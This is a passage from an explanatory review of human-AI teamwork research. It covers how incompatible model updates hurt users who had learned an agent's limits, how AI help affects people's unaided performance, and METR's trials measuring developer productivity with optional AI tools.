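| Update B | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 12 cents | 36 cents |

Update B is more accurate than the old model, but it costs this user 20 cents until they relearn the boundary. A user who accepted everything would have earned nothing with the old model and would earn 20 cents with either update. Update B therefore harms the users who had learned the agent's limits.

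A compatible update can also make part of the user's judgement out of date. After update A, the agent gets case 9 right, but the user keeps declining its help there and may never discover the improvement if they no longer see its answers to such cases.

An update's new errors do no harm in cases where a user already declines the agent's help. Bansal and colleagues therefore call an update locally compatible if it adds no errors in the cases where a particular user trusts the agent. A developer with many users can't track each person's mental model, so their compatibility score counts every new error.

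### The update experiment

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates in the assembly-line game. Each game had 150 rounds. Marvin, the AI partner, was right 80% of the time until round 75, when an update raised its accuracy to 85%.

Bansal and colleagues compared players whose agent, Marvin, did not change with three groups whose agent received an update. In one group, Marvin kept misjudging the same kinds of objects after the update. In another, it misjudged fewer kinds and made no new errors, for example misjudging only small blue squares instead of all blue squares. In the third, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously judged correctly.

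Players did better after the compatible update than with no update. After the incompatible update, they did worse than with no update, even though Marvin was more accurate, because they had to learn a new boundary. Their performance dropped right after this update and then stabilised again.

The payoffs made this result likely. On average, a player who knew the original boundary perfectly would earn 3.2 cents per round, and one who knew the new boundary perfectly would earn 3.4, so the update could add at most 0.2 cents per round. If all the new errors fell on objects that the player was used to accepting, a player who kept the old habit would see earnings drop from 3.2 to 0.2 cents per round. About five such rounds would cancel everything the player could gain from the update in the remaining 70. The same update could leave the team better off if the penalty for mistakes were smaller or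 the game had many more rounds.

The experiment shows that an update can make an agent more accurate but its team less successful. The experimenters chose where the update would introduce new errors, so the result does not indicate how often this happens in practice.

### Training a model to avoid new errors

Developers normally retrain a model to reduce its errors, regardless of which cases the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, which they call dissonance:

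total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases that the old model got right

The ordinary loss is larger when the model gives a low probability to the right answer. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1 and λ is 1, update A's total loss in the ten-case example is 1, because its only mistake is on a case that the old model also got wrong. Update B's mistake is on a case that the old model got right, so the penalty adds 1 and its total loss is 2. Training would therefore favour update A, although the two updates are equally accurate. If λ is above 1, even the old model, with its two familiar mistakes, has a lower loss than update B.

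Bansal and colleagues tested the penalty on three real datasets, on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. Developers could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of predictive performance, but high compatibility reduced performance more. Penalties that trained the new model to imitate the old one worked less well, partly because the new model reproduced the old one's mistakes and poorly calibrated probabilities.

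*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a method with a similar trade-off for training classifiers on new categories. The method is meant to preserve the margin by which a model scores the right answer above the others in the old categories, because when that margin is small, a slight change can turn a right answer into a wrong one. But this may make the model worse at the new categories.

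Without a penalty, compatibility on the real data was often low. Bansal and colleagues trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, and repeated this 500 times. The lowest average score was 0.40, for a linear model predicting deaths in hospital, which means the new model was wrong on 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. A small neural network scored 0.76 on the same data, so compatibility depended heavily on the type of model.

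The score of 0.40 needs some caution. Bansal and colleagues measured improvement by how well each model ranked patients by risk, which rose from 0.68 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They did not report the share of patients each model classified correctly. If a new model gets wrong 60% of the cases the old one got right, it can be more accurate overall only if the old model was right on less than about 63% of cases. The update may therefore have improved the ranking without making the yes-or-no predictions more accurate. The increase from 200 examples to 5,000 is also larger than in many updates.

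### Updates to language models

Recent measurements find the same effect in language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models on multiple-choice, mathematics and programming tests. They report the share of the old version's right answers that the new version gets wrong, which is 1 minus the compatibility score. These are some of their results:

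| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Old right answers | Lost after update | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Multiple choice | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Multiple choice | −0.6 | 951 | 277 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Multiple choice | +14.2 | 880 | 217 | 0.75 |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Competition mathematics | +1.8 | 449 | 248 | 0.45 |

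The change in accuracy is a poor guide to compatibility. Qwen's accuracy rose by similar amounts on two tests, but it lost under 3% of its right answers on one and 29% on the other. Mistral's compatibility score is almost as low as the worst score from 2019, but its old version had solved fewer than one in ten of the test's 5,000 problems, so it had few right answers to lose.

Many of the lost multiple-choice answers may have been lucky guesses. The models answered without working through the questions, and the losses were concentrated among answers in which the old version had little confidence. Users can't learn to rely on lucky guesses, so an update that only changes which guesses succeed lowers the compatibility score without changing any pattern of right and wrong answers that a user could have noticed.

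Some updates seem to change a model's behaviour in more regular ways. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade how relevant a passage was to a search query. They kept the instructions the same across versions and compared the grades with human ones. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, exact agreement on one collection fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with one set of instructions and rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with another. The researchers attributed some of the new errors to overly strict readings of the criteria and superficial keyword matching. A user might learn to recognise patterns like these, but would have to start again when an update changed them.

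Here too, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with people more often overall than version 3.1 but made new errors, getting 5.7% of cases wrong that the older version had got right. Random variation is unlikely to explain changes between versions, because three runs of each model in a related Gemini series gave almost identical overall results.

Neither study of language models involved users, so the harm to human-AI teams is an inference from the 2019 game. The inference is reasonable where the new errors fall on a kind of case where users have learned to trust the agent. An organisation could check for such errors by keeping a set of past cases with known answers. It could calculate a separate compatibility score for each kind of case that its staff hand to the agent, since an overall score could hide a serious change in one kind.

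Most organisations can't retrain a commercial model with a penalty for new errors, but they may be able to keep the old version for some requests. Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10% of requests that seemed most at risk back to the old model. In three tests, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points, because the old model also gave wrong answers to questions that the new one would have got right. No single warning sign worked best for every task and update.

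Another option is to teach users about each update. Bansal and colleagues doubt that this is always practical, since updates can be frequent, can change the boundary in many places and may be hard to summarise in words. They see it as a complement to compatible training, which leaves users with less to relearn.

### Unaided performance after AI help

The user's own ability can change too, and experiments have tested whether AI help weakens it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 354 people to solve 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, a randomly chosen group had a GPT-5 assistant that had been given each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could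 skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they solved.

Liu and colleagues repeated the fraction experiment with 667 people and ran a similar one on reading comprehension with 201. After exclusions, the results on the final three problems were:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after AI | Solved: no AI | Skipped: after AI | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
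| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It found a gap in problems solved of 0.45 standard deviations, but Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Weak solvers with the assistant could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. In total, exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

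The repeated experiment avoided this by testing everyone without AI at the start. The gap in problems solved shrank to 0.20 standard deviations. That gap is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in skipping could well be. In the reading experiment, the gaps in solving and skipping were both 0.42 standard deviations. The evidence that brief AI help lowers later unaided scores is therefore fairly good for these tasks, but the evidence that it makes people give up is mixed.

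How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the repeated fraction experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65% of problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. The groups had started with similar scores, but people chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between the groups could explain the gap.

People who scored lower after AI help may have learned less rather than lost skill, because participants without AI spent the session practising and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately after a session of about 15 minutes, so their results can't show whether the effect lasts or grows.

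In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, access to cheap hints seemed to slow people down on later logic puzzles but not affect their accuracy. The 124 participants solved puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with cheap hints, expensive hints or no hints available, then alone again. In the final phase, the three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for those who had never had hints and 87 for those offered expensive ones.

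The number of hints people requested did not predict how much they improved, once the analysis allowed for their initial ability. The share of time they spent working before asking for a hint weakly predicted improvement. One extra minute of independent work out of 20 was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% shorter times. Participants chose how long to work before asking, so this does not prove that waiting improves learning.

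### Good results with help, poor results without it

A board-game study shows that people's results with an AI assistant can reveal little about their own ability. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had 111 people finish a game of Othello with a chat assistant and then two similar games alone. Another 100 people played all three games alone. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move on each turn, and it would reveal that move if asked.

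People with the assistant finished the first game with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without it. In the later games, the two groups did about equally well, with a difference of 0.25 discs in favour of the group that had had help (uncertainty range −0.58 to 1.09). On average, then, the assistant did not noticeably improve or worsen people's own play.

Within the assisted group, people who did better with help tended to do worse without it (correlation −0.31 among the 97 who finished every game). Players who often asked the assistant for the best move scored higher with it and lower afterwards. Those who often explained their thinking to it did no better in the assisted game but scored higher alone. An earlier study of 139 people playing Connect Four also linked thinking aloud with better unaided play.

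Players who already found the game difficult may have asked for moves more often, so the negative correlation does not show that asking damaged anyone's skill. Li and colleagues still found the link with thinking aloud after adjusting for a few measures of initial skill, but those measures barely predicted unaided performance even among people who never had the assistant.

An earlier experiment with a faster game found no lasting effect in either direction. In Karny, Mayer and colleagues' *Learning with AI Assistance* (2024), 189 people steered a square around a circular area to intercept moving targets. An AI could continuously suggest where to click next, and the researchers randomly assigned people to have these suggestions throughout, in the first half only, in the second half only or never.

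People who always had suggestions scored about 10% better than those who never had them. When the suggestions stopped halfway through, scores fell to about the level of people who had practised alone from the start. The early help hadn't taught them extra skill or clearly prevented them from learning. With about 48 people per group, though, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the repeated fraction experiment.

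Karny and colleagues suggest that a game based on quick perception gives people less reason to let the AI think for them. The players also had to choose where to click and make every move themselves, even with suggestions on screen, whereas people in the fraction experiments could copy an answer and skip the practice. This difference may explain why the results differed, but the experiments also differed in many other ways, and nobody has varied the amount of practice within one of these tasks while keeping the help the same.

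### How a change in skill changes when to use the agent

The decision rule compares the agent's result with what the user would achieve alone, so a change in the user's skill can change the right choice even if the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent is right on 74% of problems like those in the repeated fraction experiment, and consulting it carries no penalty. A person whose own success rate falls from 77% to 71%, the averages from that experiment, should switch from declining the agent's help to accepting it. If they don't notice the fall, they will keep declining and lose three percentage points of accuracy.

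Users who overlook their own improvement can make the opposite mistake and keep asking for help too often. The 75 people in the logic-puzzle experiment who never requested a hint nearly doubled their speed, from 2.03 to 3.86 correctly placed objects per minute. As people improve, a hint that was worth requesting at the start may not be worth requesting an hour later.

The best evidence on whether AI help makes people misjudge their own ability comes from the Othello study. After playing without help, people who had previously had the assistant rated their success at 2.95 out of 7, compared with 2.51 for those who had not, although the two groups had played about equally well. Earlier success with the assistant may have inflated their view of their own ability. But they were rating games they had just finished, not predicting future results, and in both groups people who had played better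 still tended to rate themselves higher.

The logic puzzles show why someone might make this mistake. When the researchers used scores from the middle phase to predict scores in the final one, they overestimated the scores of people who had taken hints by 0.22 objects per minute and underestimated the others by 0.15. A user who judges their own ability by what they achieve with the agent would probably make a similar error. The researchers did not ask participants to predict their own scores, so this is an inference too.

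Such overconfidence would lead people to use the agent too little, but AI help may also lead them to use it too much. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison. Under the decision rule, people would then accept a less reliable agent. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people who rarely work alone never learn what they are capable of, but their experiments did not measure either process.

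These four studies show that help can change unaided performance in some tasks, and the Othello study suggests that it can also change how people see that performance. None of the studies let people choose whether to use the agent again after the unaided test, so they do not show that either change leads to worse decisions about when to use an agent.

A user who always delegates no longer sees how well they would do alone. Occasionally doing a task unaided would keep their estimate of their own ability current and give them some practice. If the agent is right on 90% of tasks and the user on 70%, doing one task in 20 alone lowers overall accuracy by one percentage point.

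## Whether people use optional AI well in real work

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers set the tasks and participants had little time to get to know the agent. Professionals know their own work far better and may use the same tools for months, so they might be better at judging when AI helps. The most direct evidence comes from software development, where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has run two trials in which developers could choose whether to use AI.

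### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial. The 16 participants were experienced developers of open-source software, which anyone can read and propose changes to. They had contributed to their project for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For almost every task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI.

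When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool as much as they liked, or not at all. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% shorter |
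| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% shorter |
| Measured effect | 19% longer (interval 2% to 39%) |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes when AI was allowed, but the developers believed afterwards that it had taken about 80.

Errors in developers' self-reported times don't explain the slowdown. On tasks with usable recordings, Becker and colleagues found a 25% slowdown using recording lengths and a 24% slowdown using the reported times. The estimate is imprecise and applies to experts working on large projects they knew well. Becker and colleagues warn against assuming that AI slowed down most developers, even at the time of the study.

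### Why optional use could make developers slower

Developers could choose whether to use AI on tasks where it was allowed, so the result reflects their choices as well as the tools. If they had wanted to finish quickly and could tell when AI would slow them down, they would have worked without it on those tasks, and access to AI would have added almost no time on average. They could also have avoided AI entirely, so by the measure of regret used earlier, they lost at least 19 minutes per 100 compared with the fastest pattern of use.

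The same AI tool can speed people up or slow them down, depending on which tasks they use it for. Suppose every task takes 100 minutes by hand, and AI cuts half of the tasks to 80 minutes but stretches the other half to 150. Someone who uses AI on every task averages 115 minutes, while someone who uses it only where it helps averages 90. We can't tell from the trial how close the real developers came to using AI only where it helps, because no group had to use it on every task. They may have avoided AI on some of the tasks where it does the most harm and still been slower overall than without it.

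They rarely declined AI altogether. Of 44 recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, only 16.4% included no prompts to a model. That figure doesn't count automatic code completion, which they used on most tasks.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One is over-optimism, which may have led developers to use AI too much. The others explain why there was less to gain from AI than they expected:

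- The developers already knew the projects well, so they were fast without help.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that AI made more mistakes in them, such as editing unrelated parts of a file.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor, and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay for older versions to work.

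The developers could have used their familiarity with a task to decide when to decline AI. Before the coin toss, they rated how much experience they had with each kind of task. AI slowed them down more on the kinds they knew well, as the decision rule predicts. Several developers noticed this pattern. One estimated that AI had saved three hours on a first attempt at Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a developer saves or shares changes. Another, who looked after a specialised part of a project, said an agent could not do better there. The evidence is only moderate, because Becker and colleagues collected the experience ratings for only the second half of the tasks.

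Developers may also have struggled to learn from experience because they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Their tasks ranged from minutes to hours, so a 19% difference would have been hard to notice. They misjudged the effect of AI even though they were quite good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

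Some developers may have preferred AI even though it was slower. A few said it made work feel easier, and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial. Spending 119 minutes on easier work instead of 100 on harder work can be a reasonable choice, at least for the developer. But this preference can't be the whole explanation, because on average the developers thought AI was saving them time.

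The trial may also have encouraged overuse. Several developers said that taking part had sometimes led them to use AI unproductively. Becker and colleagues found no clear difference in slowdown between these developers and those who said they had used AI as normal, but the groups were small. They also found no clear sign that developers improved over their first 50 hours with Cursor. One developer with more than 50 hours of experience was faster with AI, but a second, later found to have had over 100 hours, was slower. Including the second developer lowers the estimated gain for the experienced group from about 25% to about zero.

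### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can carry out a whole task. The trial covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Effect of allowing AI on completion time | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
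| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so on their own they do not show that AI saved time. The change for the returning developers is large, but only ten of the original 16 came back.

METR considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because developers kept themselves or some of their tasks out of the trial. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. This selection happened before tasks were randomly assigned, so random assignment can't correct it.

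Withholding tasks from a trial can hide much of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the rest. Access to AI saves 20% of the total time. If the developer withholds 30 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps, only ten of the 70 tasks left in the trial benefit, and the measured saving is about 7%.

Other problems affected the results. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers who disliked working without AI from taking part. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks when the coin toss had ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than the trial suggests,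 but that the data are very weak evidence of how much.

### Whether developers can pick the right tasks

METR's argument that the trial underestimates the benefit depends on developers being right about where AI helps. If their expectations were unrelated to the real benefit, withholding the tasks they expected AI to help with most would make the estimate less precise but would not lower it on average. Developers in the first trial were wrong about the average effect, which gives some reason to doubt their expectations, although people can misjudge the average and still know which tasks benefit most.

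In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to estimate how much AI reduced completion time. The estimated reduction was 6% across all tasks, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the others. Developers therefore seem able to predict, to some extent, where AI helps.

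This evidence is weak. TFD chose the one-hour threshold after some experimentation, partly because higher thresholds gave larger differences, and did not report how uncertain the estimates were. Developers are also more likely to predict a saving of an hour on a long task, so the difference may only reflect AI helping more on long tasks. Even on tasks where developers expected to save less, the estimate favours AI, so the comparison does not identify a group of tasks on which they should have declined it.

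TFD also estimated the effect for each developer, and the largest saving was 25%. To estimate roughly what the trial missed, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that their savings were near the top of the observed range, which gives an overall saving of 20%. Selection could plausibly hide a large benefit, but the 20% figure is based on this assumption, not on data about the missing tasks.

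### Evidence from late 2026

METR had suggested giving every participant the same task as one way to avoid these problems. It tried this in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

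Fixing the task prevents participants from holding back the work they expect AI to help with most. But it also removes their choice of which tasks to give to AI, and everyone in the pilot had an AI model. The pilot therefore shows how much a better model can add, but not whether people know when to work without AI.

Other evidence from 2026 also points to large benefits. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a July note listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents more than double what an individual Anthropic researcher achieves. The argument depends on those assumptions because the amount of code is a poor measure of useful work. In the first METR trial, developers took longer when they could use AI, even though they wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast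 work, a difference that could be due to chance.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster the company as a whole was improving its models. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving them on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The assessment does not include a comparison with staff working without AI.

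The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current tools. But faster work does not show that people have become better at choosing when to use AI. In the earlier example, suppose a newer model cuts the good tasks to 40 minutes and the bad ones to 110. Someone who uses it on every task now averages 75 minutes instead of 115, with no better judgement than before. Using it only on the good tasks would lower the average to 70, so good judgement now saves 5 minutes per task instead of 25.

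### The benefit people feel and the benefit researchers measure

In the first trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points. Surveys still rely on such self-estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent estimated that AI had made them three times as fast. Median estimates of its effect on the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

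AI can speed up a task more than it raises the value of a person's time, because people choose different tasks when they have AI. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten, but the dashboard is worth only as much as two hours of their usual work. AI has made them ten times as fast at building dashboards but has only doubled the value of that hour. A person who notices only the speed could spend a lot of time on work that AI does quickly but that has little value.

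Some signs suggest that people overstate the value too. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured benefit, gave lower estimates than any other group, although they may also do different work. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the questions about value. METR could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in the first trial were working more slowly with it. Both results can be true, because they come from different people and the trial measured speed rather than value.

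The survey has its own selection problem, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. But many who responded seem to value AI highly. The median respondent claimed they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access for a month, though METR considers this weak evidence because employers, not workers, receive most of the benefit.

Usage records avoid some of the problems of memory, but they cover only the tasks on which people chose to use AI. METR (2026) analysed transcripts from seven of its technical staff who used the coding agent Claude Code in January. Estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit and believes the true gain in productivity was much lower. Staff presumably gave the agent the work that suited it, so the savings do not apply to the rest of their jobs.

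### Costs and errors that users may miss

Developers can also misjudge AI by counting only their own time and leaving out the hours that colleagues spend reviewing and repairing the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the company Faros AI collected automatically from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Up to May 2026, individual developers continued to produce more, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change all grew several times faster than output. Nobody assigned AI to these teams at random, so other changes may have contributed.

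Automatic tests do not catch all of these problems. In March 2026, METR researchers found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed the tests in a standard benchmark. A developer who adopts an agent's code whenever it passes such tests will therefore accept a lot of code that an experienced reviewer would reject.

An older experiment shows that professionals in other fields can also miss an agent's errors. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had access to OpenAI's GPT-4. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, those with access completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% higher.

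The researchers also designed a business case to be beyond the model's abilities. Consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with details from interviews. About 84% of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. GPT-4 is long out of date, so this result does not show where current models fail. Different consultants did the two kinds of work, so nobody had the chance to use AI on the suitable tasks and decline it on the unsuitable one.

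Some of the consultants with access to GPT-4 received a short training in how to use it, and they did worse on the business case than those who had access but no training. The training may have made them more willing to rely on the model without helping them see that it was poorly suited to this case. Guided practice in the transit game may have had the same effect.
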